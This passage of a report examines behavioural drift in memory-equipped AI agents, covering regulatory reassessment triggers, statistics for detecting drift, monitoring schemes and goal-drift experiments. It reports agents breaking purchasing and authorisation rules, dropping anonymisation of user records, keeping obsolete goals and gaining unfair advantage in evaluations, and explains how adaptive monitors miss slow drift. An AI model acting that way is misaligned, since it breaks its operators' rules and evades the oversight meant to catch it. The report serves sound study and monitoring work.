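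The words "about to be" fit a change that somebody decides on and can seek permission for first. Nobody decided that the hospital's agent should flag fewer scans, so the manufacturer had no occasion to file before a note about dismissed flags finally changed the agent's behavior. The FDA could reasonably reply that the manufacturer chose to sell a device that rewrites its own memory and should have dealt with the consequences in its first submission.

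In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer submits a plan with its application, and if the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each, as the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. The FDA's current guidance for AI-enabled software is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It is a set of recommendations, and another law firm, Knobbe Martens, quotes the FDA's statement that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". Once the FDA has authorised a plan, though, the manufacturer can rely on it only for changes that follow it.

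The plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises as the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. For the hospital's agent they might look like this:

1. **Description of modifications.** The agent may use reviewers' decisions to adjust how it ranks scans that are already on its urgent list. It may not use them to take a type of scan off the list.
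2. **Modification protocol.** Each month the manufacturer runs a fixed set of scans against a memory snapshot. If the agent flags fewer than 90 per cent of the urgent ones, the manufacturer restores the last memory that passed.
3. **Impact assessment.** The main benefit is fewer false alarms. The main risk is a missed emergency, and it is greater at hospitals where overworked staff dismiss good flags.

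Under this plan, the manufacturer would have restored an earlier version of the memory in the fourth month. It would have needed a new submission only if it had wanted to keep the change. It might also have found the problem sooner, because the notes about dismissals had begun to remove whole types of scan from the list, which the first part of the plan forbids.

Plans can also cover modifications that the software makes automatically, according to McDermott Will & Emery's account of the 2023 draft. The guidance also deals with local adaptation, where copies of a device change in different ways at different hospitals. Copies of an agent with memory normally diverge in this way too.

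Describing the modifications is the harder problem, because the FDA recommends a limited number of specific ones that the manufacturer can verify and validate. "The agent will adjust its ranking within these limits" might qualify, but "the agent will remember whatever seems useful" almost certainly would not. The scheme therefore suits a memory with a narrow purpose, and a manufacturer that wants its agent to store anything it finds useful would probably have to restrict the memory first.

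### Frozen and learning systems in aviation

Aviation authorities distinguish between AI systems by when they learn. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates learned AI, which engineers train beforehand and then hold fixed, from learning AI, which keeps changing in operation. Engineers can examine a learned system before approval and treat a retrained one as a new version. Tests before approval cannot cover everything a learning system will become. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made a similar distinction in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which covers models that engineers have trained offline and frozen, and leaves models that learn in service for later.

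The airliner's agent falls between the two categories. Its weights are frozen, so an engineer would call it a learned system. But the authorities make the distinction because a system may stop behaving as it did in the tests, and the agent has done so. If an applicant called it "learned", the label would not provide the assurance it is supposed to give. Neither document is binding, so the applicant would have to settle the question with the authority before certification.

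The binding American and European rules concern changes to an approved design. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major and needs a more demanding approval. The holder of the design approval usually proposes the classification. If the fall to 86 per cent were a design change, it would be hard to classify as minor.

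Accumulated memory may not count as a design change, however. The approved design consists of the drawings and specifications that define the product, and the notes that one aircraft's agent writes don't change either. Airlines already update navigation databases every 28 days without having the aircraft approved again, and the authorities rely on controls over the organisations and processes that produce the databases. An agent's notes have no comparable supplier, since the agent writes them in flight and nobody checks them before it uses them. The question will most likely never arise in a cockpit, because a regulator would want the memory kept from changing, or cleared before each flight, as a condition of approval.

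Civil aviation is among the sectors where the AI Act has only limited direct application and AI requirements come in through the sector's own laws, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains. In the Omnibus, the European Union amended its main aviation regulation accordingly. When the Commission adopts detailed aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take account of the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. That section includes Article 15, so the provision on feedback loops should influence future aviation rules. Article 43(4), which contains the exception for planned learning, is in a different section, so aviation's own law on design changes will continue to determine when an aircraft system needs a new approval.

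### Testing commitments in defence

The warship's agent is outside the AI Act, which exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. In defence, the authority that decides to field a system is usually part of the government that wants to use it, and most of the rules are internal policy.

In June 2026, the US Department of War announced Agent Network, in which AI agents are meant to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Richard and colleagues quote the department's commitment to "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. This goes beyond a single acceptance test because testing would continue after the system enters service. But the quoted commitment doesn't specify an interval or threshold for testing, or whether six months of retained state would be a reason to test again.

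The department's older 2023 policy on autonomy in weapon systems, Directive 3000.09, calls for renewed testing if a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning. No other rule in the four sectors comes as close to naming accumulated state as a trigger. Even so, it would probably not require retesting the flagging agent, because the directive governs weapons and the agent advises an officer. "Operating state" also seems to mean a mode such as searching or tracking, not the contents of a memory.

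Current American policy also puts pressure on all testing. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, a January 2026 strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release and creates a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. A presidential memorandum of 5 June called for reliable and controllable AI and for standard testing methods, but it neither named an office to provide that assurance nor directed money to it. The department cut the staff of its operational test office roughly in half in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The commentary argues for a larger testing capacity, so its selection of facts is not neutral, but its claims are specific enough for the department to dispute.

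Under the 30-day rule, every new model is a declared change, which gives testers a reason to act. But tests with an empty memory would miss any damage the new model does to existing notes, as happened in AgingBench. Frequent model changes could therefore fill the approval record with tests that don't examine the inherited memory.

The Pentagon's security approvals are much slower. A single authority to operate, the permission to run a system on a government network, takes twelve to eighteen months, according to War on the Rocks. Congress has written a continuous form of this authorisation into law. Such approvals concern security, so an agent could keep its permission to run while missing more and more radar contacts.

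The UK Ministry of Defence set out its policy on dependable AI in Joint Service Publication 936, whose first part dates from November 2024. It binds the ministry's own staff and covers a system's whole life, including the period after delivery. British defence practice relies on a safety case, a form of assurance case that the people responsible must keep up to date. If the safety case for the warship's agent states that it flags 95 per cent of suspicious contacts, a fall to 86 per cent undermines the case, whatever the cause. This is a sensible way to deal with memory, because nobody has to decide whether a note is "learning" or a "change", but it works only if somebody measures the figure again. If the case rests on a tested version number, it will look sound as long as that number stays the same, even if the agent's performance falls.

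### Triggers compared

The last column gives the likely answer for the flagging agent after six months of notes and no software update.

| Regime | Binding trigger | Guidance or policy | Who decides first | Re-assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, recruitment tool, from 2 December 2027 | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the purpose | Guidelines on substantial modification were pending in June 2026 | The provider, subject to national market authorities | Probably yes, unless the provider planned for the change and performance stays within its limits. Unclear whether a note is a "change" |
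| EU AI Act, private-sector system already on the market by then | A significant change in design | The recitals point to an assessment by type and model | The provider | Probably no |
| US medical device cleared without a change plan | A significant change that the manufacturer is about to make | The 2025 guidance recommends how to write a plan | The manufacturer, subject to the FDA | Unclear, because nobody decided to make the change |
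| US medical device with an authorised plan | A significant change outside the plan | The same guidance sets out the plan's three parts | The manufacturer, under a plan that the FDA has authorised | No, if the manufacturer restores a memory that passes. Probably yes, if it keeps the change |
| Civil aviation, US and EU | A change to the approved design | FAA and EASA documents from 2024 separate frozen systems from learning ones | The holder of the design approval, subject to the authority | Unclear. The authority would probably restrict the memory before approval |
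| US defence, decision support | No specific statutory trigger for retained memory | The Agent Network commitment covers testing during fielding. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons | The authority that fields the system | Not automatically |
| UK defence | No specific statutory trigger for retained memory | Joint Service Publication 936 and the system's safety case | The people responsible for the safety case | Yes, if the case relies on the 95 per cent figure and somebody measures it again |

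## Measuring how far behaviour has moved from the tested baseline

The safety case for the warship's agent holds only if somebody measures again how often it flags suspicious contacts. Repeating the old tests and comparing the scores may not show whether its behaviour has changed. An agent's scores vary from run to run even when its memory stays the same, so a lower score may be due to chance, and the average can stay the same even when behaviour has changed.

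### The procedure

Suppose the workshop's owners want to know whether three months of notes have made their agent more likely to break a purchasing rule. They could proceed like this:

1. Record and fix everything that should stay the same, including the model version, instructions, tools, documents and starting memory.
2. Run a set of requests many times from that starting memory, restoring it after every run, and see how much the results vary.
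3. Choose what to measure, and how large a change would matter, before looking at any later results.
4. Run the same requests from a snapshot of the current memory, again restoring it after every run.
5. Conclude that behaviour has moved only if the difference is larger than run-to-run variation would plausibly produce.

The list of things to hold constant is close to the one Richard and colleagues give, but it should also include the test computers. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-percentage-point gap in scores between the set-ups with the most and least computing resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. If the owners moved their tests to a cheaper server, they could wrongly attribute the server's effect to the agent's notes. A simple precaution is to retest the starting memory in the same week as the current one, alternating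 between them so that any change in the machines affects both.

### Variation when nothing has changed

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's scores vary when the same test is repeated. They ran three open models in two coding-agent frameworks at two randomness settings, testing each configuration ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. Within a single configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A three-point drop between one run in January and one in April is therefore weak evidence that the agent's behaviour has changed.

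The runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their text and ended up solving the problem in different ways.

Setting the model's randomness (its temperature) to zero did not stop this, because the software and hardware that run the model also introduce small differences. It also changed how well the agents performed. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4 per cent of the tasks in the simpler framework at its recommended temperature and 20.4 per cent at zero. Bjarnason and colleagues used frameworks that never summarise the conversation, so an agent whose framework does may vary more.

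Scores on a single task can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on ordinary business software, one model's scores on one task ranged from 0.000 to 0.679, even though the software started from the same state each time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task on which a new configuration seemed to gain 0.300 in single attempts, but both configurations scored 0.800 every time when the runs were repeated. An operator who tries a request once before a handover and once after it could easily find a similar apparent change.

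### Why trials that write to memory are not independent

Trials that write to memory are not independent, as with the workshop's 500 test requests, because a note from one trial can affect later ones. Clearing the memory between trials may not be enough to prevent this. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the record of code changes from earlier trials. A tester therefore has to restore the files, accounts and open orders as well as the notes.

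Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, explain what an independent trial is in this setting. They study methods that improve an agent by rewriting its prompts, skills or memory while the weights stay fixed. They divide the variance of an observed score into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \sigma^2 + \tau^2$$

The first part, $\sigma^2$, is the variance among repeated tests of the same memory. The second, $\tau^2$, is the variance in true quality among memories grown separately. In over a thousand separate runs of these methods, the standard deviation $\sigma$ ranged from about 1 to 4.5 points, and $\tau$ from 0 to 12.3. So the same method could sometimes produce agents of very different quality.

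An operator taking over one agent needs to know only about that agent's memory. She can restore one snapshot many times and count each run as a trial. A developer making a claim about every agent of the same design also has to allow for $\tau$, the variation between agents. Suppose violation rates average 4 per cent across such agents, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the developer runs 1,140 trials on a single agent's memory, the estimated average has a standard error of 2.1 points, almost all of it because that agent may differ from the average. Spreading the same trials over 20 agents with separate histories reduces the standard error to 0.7 points.

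Zeng and colleagues measured agents that a program was designed to improve, so their figures don't show how much the notes of two ordinary workshops would differ.

### What to measure

Anthropic advises testers to grade what an agent produced, since agents often find valid methods that the test's designers didn't expect. This is sensible for measuring skill, but the workshop's rule about second quotations concerns the method. The agent can buy the right motor at a good price and still break the rule. The owners therefore need to measure how the agent reached its order, preferably with something software can check, such as whether two quotations were on file before it ordered.

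They should also compare results task by task. An agent might at first succeed in 80 per cent of its attempts at each of 100 tasks, then three months later always succeed at 80 of them and always fail at the other 20. Its average success rate would still be 80 per cent, and the share of tasks on which it succeeds in five attempts out of five, a measure of consistency, would have risen from 33 to 80 per cent. Only a task-by-task comparison would show that the agent can no longer do 20 of the tasks.

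It is better to choose one or two main measures in advance and treat the rest as hints about where to look, because testing many measures produces false alarms. If the owners test twelve unrelated measures, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they have a 46 per cent chance of at least one when nothing has changed. Repeating one such test every week gives a 64 per cent chance after 20 weeks, so it is better to make a test stricter if it will be repeated.

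### How many trials a small change takes

Suppose the agent broke a purchasing rule in 2 per cent of trials from its starting memory, and the owners want to detect a rise to 4 per cent. They accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80 per cent power). For trials from two fixed memories, the sample-size formula that Zeng and colleagues use becomes

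$$n \ge 2v\left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where $n$ is the number of independent trials for each memory and $\Delta$ is the rise, here 0.02. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent level and 80 per cent power. The variance of a single trial with failure rate $p$ is $p(1-p)$, and $v$ is the average for the two memories:

$$v = \frac{0.02 \times 0.98 + 0.04 \times 0.96}{2} = 0.029$$

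This gives $n \approx 1{,}140$, or about 2,280 trials in all. Larger changes need far fewer trials to detect. A rise from 2 to 10 per cent takes about 135 trials per memory, whereas a rise from 2 to 3 per cent takes about 3,800.

A workshop that places ten orders a day would need 114 days to collect 1,140 orders, and its agent would be adding notes to its memory the whole time. With a snapshot of that memory, testers can run all the trials from the same starting point in an afternoon, if they can afford the computing.

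*Remembering More, Risking More* tested its office agents with only 40 probes at each checkpoint. Forty independent trials per state are enough to detect a rise from 10 to 35 per cent, roughly the size of the increases in that study, but of little use for rare violations. If the true rate is 4 per cent, a set of 40 trials will contain no violations about one time in five.

Using the same requests in both states can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. In the best case, every request that caused a violation before still causes one, so the comparison depends only on the new violations, and about 390 pairs are enough. Run-to-run variation makes the reduction smaller, because a request may fail in one state and succeed in the other by chance.

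Measures other than rare violations require fewer runs, though still more than most people would guess. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which compares coding agents on one task, estimates that detecting a model upgrade takes about 21 runs of each version, and telling different agents apart takes between 39 and 113.

If the owners run the full test and find 23 violations in 1,140 trials before and 46 in 1,140 after, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase is 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points. They can be fairly sure that the agent has changed. They would still have to decide whether a 4 per cent violation rate is too high and whether it calls for a new approval.

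A small test can miss a real rise in violations. With 2 violations in 100 trials before and 4 in 100 after, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 2.7 percentage points to a rise of 6.7. The difference is not statistically significant, but the violation rate could have risen from 2 per cent to nearly 9 per cent. The owners can claim that the agent's behaviour is stable only if the whole interval lies below the largest rise they would tolerate.

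### Jensen-Shannon divergence

Violations are rare, so testers often also measure something that happens on every task, such as which tools the agent calls. Suppose that in the original tests 70 per cent of the workshop agent's tool calls looked up prices, 20 per cent looked up purchasing rules, and 10 per cent asked an operator to confirm something. With the current memory, price lookups have fallen to 50 per cent, confirmation requests have risen to 30 per cent, and rule lookups are still at 20 per cent.

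Jensen-Shannon divergence turns the difference between two such sets of shares, $P$ and $Q$, into one number. The calculation first takes their average, $M = (P+Q)/2$, and then measures how far each set lies from it:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

For the workshop, $P = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10)$, $Q = (0.50, 0.20, 0.30)$ and $M = (0.60, 0.20, 0.20)$. The middle tool contributes nothing because its share is the same in all three. The two sums are

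$$0.70\ln\frac{0.70}{0.60} + 0.10\ln\frac{0.10}{0.20} = 0.0386$$

$$0.50\ln\frac{0.50}{0.60} + 0.30\ln\frac{0.30}{0.20} = 0.0305$$

and half their total is about 0.035. The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. Dividing by $\ln 2$ gives the same result in bits, about 0.050. The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical and reaches its maximum, 0.693 nats or 1 bit, when the two sets have no tool in common.

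Two samples of tool calls hardly ever match exactly, so the divergence between them is usually above zero even if the agent has not changed. With 50 independent calls in each sample, chance alone produces a divergence above roughly 0.030 nats in one comparison out of 20, so a value of 0.035 would be only slightly above that limit. With 500 calls in each, the limit is about 0.003. The real limits are higher because calls within the same task depend on one another. A tester can estimate them by randomly splitting the repeated baseline runs into two groups, calculating the divergence between the groups, and repeating this many times.

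Even a divergence well above the limit doesn't show that the agent has become worse. In this example the agent asks for confirmation three times as often, which may make it safer. If the third tool had placed orders without asking anyone, the same shares would still have given 0.035. The formula also ignores direction, so a return from the later shares to the original ones scores 0.035 too. But an agent can switch from Harlow to Brandt without changing its mix of tools at all, and the divergence is then zero.

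The work may also have changed instead of the agent. Suppose the agent's calls divide 75, 20 and 5 per cent for small orders and 25, 20 and 55 per cent for large ones. If large orders grow from a tenth of all calls to half, the overall shares move from $P$ to $Q$ exactly, although the agent treats both kinds of order as it always did. A tester using live data therefore has to compare orders of the same size, whereas a fixed probe set keeps the mix of orders constant automatically.

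### The frozen reference copy

Fixed probes can miss what people now ask for, so the owners can also compare the live agent with a frozen reference copy on current work. They give the copy a sample of the live requests, perhaps one in twenty, and restore its starting memory after each one. The copy must not act on the real world, so its orders go to a simulated supplier. Otherwise, the workshop would receive a duplicate motor.

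If the two instances act differently, the difference may be due to chance. To check, the owners can run a sampled request several times from the certified memory and several times from a snapshot of the current one, then see whether results differ more often between the two memories than between runs from the same memory. Ning and Li handled the same problem with growing document stores by asking each question twice with each store.

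Testers can record every tool result the operating agent received and supply it to the copy, but this works only while both make the same calls. If the operating agent asked Brandt for a price and the copy asks Harlow, there is no recorded reply, so the testers must either stop there or simulate Harlow's answer. Richard and colleagues therefore treat replay as evidence about the recorded configuration, not about the deployed system as a whole.

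The more serious weakness is that the operating agent's past actions may have changed the situation in which both instances now work. Suppose the agent has bought only from Brandt for six months, and Harlow has closed the workshop's account for lack of business. Given today's request and supplier list, the copy also picks Brandt. The two choices match, even though the agent's stored preference led Harlow to close the account.

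Operators also adapt. If they have noticed that the agent skips second quotations, they may have started adding "and get two quotations" to every request. The copy receives the same wording, so both instances comply and the comparison shows no change. Running old requests in a simulation of the workshop as it was at approval would reveal both problems.

The copy can also be wrong when the operating agent is right. For example, an instance with no record of yesterday's order cannot interpret a request to "return the rest of yesterday's order". Some disagreement therefore suggests that the memory is working as intended. A high rate of disagreement is a reason to read the individual cases, but it does not measure harm.

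### Probes, copies and continuous monitoring

Continuous monitoring costs the least to start because it needs no extra runs of the agent. Software counts events such as tool calls, refusals and operator corrections during ordinary work, and compares recent figures with earlier ones. Anthropic recommends production monitoring because it shows what real users do and finds problems that prepared tests miss. Anthropic also warns that the signals can be noisy, that problems reach users before the developer learns of them, and that there is usually no known right answer to grade against.

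| Method | Requests | Comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled probes on snapshots | A fixed list | Current memory against starting memory | Misses new kinds of request and anything that happens between checks |
| Frozen reference copy | A sample of live requests | Operating agent against certified agent | Misses changes that past actions have already made to the environment |
| Continuous monitoring | All live requests | Recent behaviour against earlier behaviour | Cannot by itself separate a change in the agent from a change in the work |

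For an incoming operator, probes on a snapshot are the best first test. They don't need a long record of live work, they can run before the operator takes responsibility, and they hold the requests constant. Monitoring is more useful afterwards, when a sudden rise in corrections could prompt an early round of probes. A frozen copy is worth maintaining mainly where the work changes too quickly for a fixed list of probes to stay representative.

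### MI9 and the Agent Stability Index

Two published schemes for continuous monitoring show what is possible, but little has been validated. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), written largely from within the model-risk department at Barclays, describes a framework for supervising agents while they run. Drift detection, one of the framework's six parts, keeps a separate baseline for each goal the agent may be pursuing, so the workshop's large orders would not be compared with its small ones if they counted as a separate goal. It applies Jensen-Shannon divergence to the frequency and order of events. For quantities such as response time, it uses the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether recent values tend to rank higher or lower than old ones.

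In one of the paper's examples, a compliance agent raises fewer alerts while its stated goal stays the same, and MI9 sends it for human review. The flagging agent with overworked reviewers would be such a case. In MI9, drift is a risk factor that can lead to closer supervision, not proof of a violation, which is the right way to use a number like 0.035.

MI9's reported detection rate of 99.81 per cent comes from 1,033 synthetic scenarios. One language model wrote the scenarios, another produced the logs, and a language model scored the results. The largest categories were attacks such as prompt injection, in which hidden text gives the agent instructions, and 362 scenarios contained no attack. None of the listed categories was slow drift from ordinary memory. The result therefore provides almost no evidence of whether MI9 would detect drift from three months of notes about reviewers. Wang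 and colleagues say that the framework still needs validation in live systems.

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes an Agent Stability Index that combines twelve measures into one score between 0 and 1, where 1 means perfect stability. They fall into four groups:

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers, stability of reasoning, calibration of confidence |
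| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools, their order, their settings |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Agreement, efficiency of handoffs, adherence to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of answers, new kinds of error, rate of human intervention |

The first 20 interactions are the baseline. The index is the weighted average over a rolling window of 50 interactions, and drift counts as detected when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

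The list gives operators useful measures to choose from, but the single score can hide large changes in behaviour. Within each group the three measures count equally. If the workshop agent's choice of tools changed as much as the scale allows and every other measure stayed perfect, the index would fall only to 0.92. If the order and settings of its tools also changed completely, the index would be exactly 0.75, still not below the threshold. A fall in human intervention also counts towards stability, even if the operators have merely stopped checking.

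Rath's results come entirely from simulation. In 847 workflows, the index typically fell below 0.85 after 73 interactions, and task success dropped from 87.3 to 50.6 per cent in the systems that drifted. The limitations section mentions financial services data and observation windows of up to 18 months, which could suggest field evidence, but the method describes simulated histories that represent those periods. Small p-values show only that the simulated groups differ, so they don't make up for the lack of field data.

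In simulation, workflows with explicit long-term memory kept 21 per cent more of their stability than those that relied on conversation history. That may be true of some systems, but *Remembering More, Risking More* tested real models and found more violations as memory grew. The simulation and the experiments measured different things, and only the experiments ran actual agents. Neither the 0.75 threshold nor the 73 interactions should go into a contract or a safety case as an established figure.

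### Baselines that absorb slow drift

A monitor that compares all behaviour with the first week will keep raising alarms about changes the owners accepted long ago. Many monitors therefore update their baseline over time. Richard and colleagues cite work in which monitors with adaptive baselines detected problems such as goal drift and cost spikes faster than fixed thresholds did. But a monitor that updates its baseline can miss slow change, as the retailer's provider would if it compared each month only with the one before.

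Suppose the share of calls in which the workshop's agent orders without confirmation, $X_t$, rises by $r = 0.5$ points every week, and the monitor moves its baseline $B_t$ a fifth of the way towards the latest value:

$$B_{t+1} = B_t + \alpha\,(X_t - B_t), \qquad \alpha = 0.2$$

At first the gap between $X_t$ and $B_t$ widens. As it widens, the baseline moves faster, until both rise by the same amount each week. The gap then stays at

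$$\frac{r}{\alpha} = \frac{0.5}{0.2} = 2.5 \text{ points}$$

An alarm set at 5 points never sounds, even though the share rises from 10 to 30 per cent over 40 weeks. With these settings, the monitor can detect a steady rise only if it is faster than one point a week.

Jensen-Shannon divergence makes the problem worse because for small changes it is roughly proportional to the square of the change. If behaviour moves from $P$ to $Q$ in 20 equal steps, the divergence between neighbouring steps is at most 0.00014 nats. All 20 of these divergences add up to only about a twentieth of the 0.035 nats between $P$ and $Q$.

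MI9 uses sliding windows and adjusts its thresholds to past variability, so it could be vulnerable in both respects, since an agent that gradually becomes more erratic also widens the range that counts as normal. As a partial safeguard, it adopts a new baseline only when the agent declares a change of goal and the agent's behaviour fits that change. Rath's baseline of the first 20 interactions cannot drift, but it is far too small to establish how often an agent makes rare mistakes. An agent that breaks a rule in 2 per cent of interactions would show no violation in about two-thirds of such baselines.

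The owners can keep an adaptive baseline to detect sudden changes and also compare the agent with the results its approval is based on. In the example, the difference from those results would exceed the 5-point alarm threshold in the eleventh week. When the owners accept a change, they can record the new results as an additional baseline and keep the original, so that next year's operator can see how much the agent's behaviour has changed in total.

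## Telling drift from justified adaptation and finding its cause

If the workshop's owners find that their agent now breaks a purchasing rule in 4 per cent of trials instead of 2, they know its behaviour has changed, but not whether its notes caused the change or whether the change was justified. Those two questions need different evidence. *ConMem* (2026), a method for testing what a memory does, runs each request with and without the memory and assesses its effect separately from the quality of the answers. In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026), a similar audit for robots, showing that a stored history alters a robot's actions is only the first step.

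### Identical actions with opposite verdicts

Richard and colleagues describe a military system that reorders priorities across several levels of command as the situation changes. Such a system might move a bridge to the top of its list because a new report shows enemy vehicles heading there. It might also do so because the commander ordered it to "keep the bridge open", meaning open to civilian traffic, and it took this as an order to defend the bridge. The list is the same either way, but the first change is the adaptation the commander wants, and the second is drift. The new list also changes the tasks of units further down, whose officers have even less chance of knowing the reason. Richard and colleagues conclude that military testing has no established criterion for telling the two apart.

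A learned shortcut can be just as ambiguous. The workshop's agent stops asking for second quotations on Brandt motors, which saves two days per order. If the accounts office has agreed fixed prices with Brandt and waived the rule requiring a second quotation, the agent has adapted correctly. If the agent has only learned that nobody complains when it skips the quotation, it has drifted, even if every motor arrives early at a good price.

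An agent can also keep following an operator's preference after a handover. Suppose the day operator asked for express delivery because his repairs were urgent, and the agent still pays for it on the night shift, when the work can wait. That is drift if the request was the day operator's own, but not if the workshop manager had ordered express delivery for both shifts.

The owners can't settle any of these cases from the agent's memory. It may contain the line "second quotation not needed for Brandt", and by that line the agent is behaving perfectly. But the owners need to check the line itself, so they need a standard that the agent did not write.

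### Four possible standards

The original mandate, meaning the purpose and rules in the certified configuration, is the easiest standard to find, and the agent's notes can't alter it. But under this standard every later change is a fault, so an agent that followed the accounts office's waiver would count as having drifted.

Current authorised instructions solve that problem, and software can sometimes check whether an agent follows them. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measures whether agents exceed limits on data, tools, scope and time. Among tasks where drift occurred at least once, it occurred in about 83 to 86 per cent of repeated runs on average, so chance variation probably doesn't fully explain it. But instructions don't settle every choice. Harlow and Brandt are both approved suppliers, so an agent can prefer either without exceeding a limit. In the bridge example, the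 wording of the order is itself in dispute, so somebody has to ask the commander what he meant.

Checking the facts helps in the bridge case, since the enemy vehicles were either heading there or not. But a well-sourced report can turn out to be false, and an agent that ignored such reports would be worse than one that acted on them, so it is fairer to ask what the agent had good reason to believe at the time. Facts also don't determine priorities. Harlow's parcel was late, but the owners have to decide how much punctuality matters compared with price.

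Expert reviewers can weigh such things, but they are slow, they disagree, and they may be influenced by how the purchase turned out or by the agent's own explanation. Language models used as reviewers can also be influenced by the agent's explanation. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised these models' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent. A sensible precaution is to show reviewers the request, the facts and the rules before the agent's notes.

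The owners can combine these standards. A current authorised instruction takes precedence over the original mandate. Where no current instruction applies, the owners can check whether the mandate and the facts available at the time support the change, and leave the remaining cases to reviewers. Without a waiver, the skipped quotation fails immediately. The Harlow note would go to the reviewers, who would probably decide that one late parcel doesn't justify a lasting preference. For some changes the evidence won't support either verdict, and the owners should record these as undetermined.

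### Experiments on goal drift

Researchers who study goal drift usually avoid this difficulty by giving the agent an explicit goal and counting any departure from it as drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage investments for a fictional company, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails then argued for the other goal, but never told the agent to change. If $\phi_b$ is the share of the budget that went to suitable investments in a baseline run without this pressure, and $\phi_e$ the share in the test run, the drift score is

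$$GD = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

An agent scores 0.2 if it puts 80 per cent of its budget into suitable stocks in the baseline run and 60 per cent under pressure.

The tests covered four models from 2024, with 20 random variations of each set-up. With a simply worded goal, the scores over 30 simulated quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Drift fell significantly in every model when the instructions described the assigned goal as its "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other goal.

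In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit for a while and then return to reducing emissions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no purchases that counted as drift, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. The agents were generally worse at selling the stocks left over from the temporary goal than at buying the right new ones. An incoming operator should therefore check what an agent has left in place as well as what it does next.

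Arike and colleagues also tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, drift was much lower in most cases, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they kept the phase but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

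Newer models resist the pressure much better but can still inherit drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted over 30 steps. Each model then took over from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually seemed to identify the right goal but had difficulty acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

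This is close to upgrading the model in a running agent, where the new model inherits a history it didn't create. However, the inherited material was one continuous conversation rather than stored notes. It also came from a single drifted run, so the result doesn't show how common inherited drift is. In a second setting, a hospital emergency room, most of the models recovered well from the same kind of takeover.

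Two of the experiments also show why the original mandate is a poor standard. In one, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its system prompt to require lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, so they fully complied with the original mandate while failing to follow their current instructions. In the other, the emergency room experiment, the system prompt told the agent to put insured patients first, while deaths in the queue and messages from the administration pushed it towards treating the sickest first. An agent that moved a dying uninsured patient up the queue therefore scored as drifting. That score correctly measures obedience, but few expert reviewers would call the change a fault.

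Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, found similar cases in software work. Each agent had a rule in its system prompt and 12 programming tasks, while comments in the code gave reasons to break the rule. One rule was to put speed ahead of repeated login checks, and the comments raised security concerns. GPT-5 mini broke this rule in none of its ten runs at first and in all ten by the ninth task. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke it. Comments could also make agents less careful. Grok Code Fast 1 stopped anonymising user records in response to comments about harm to accuracy.

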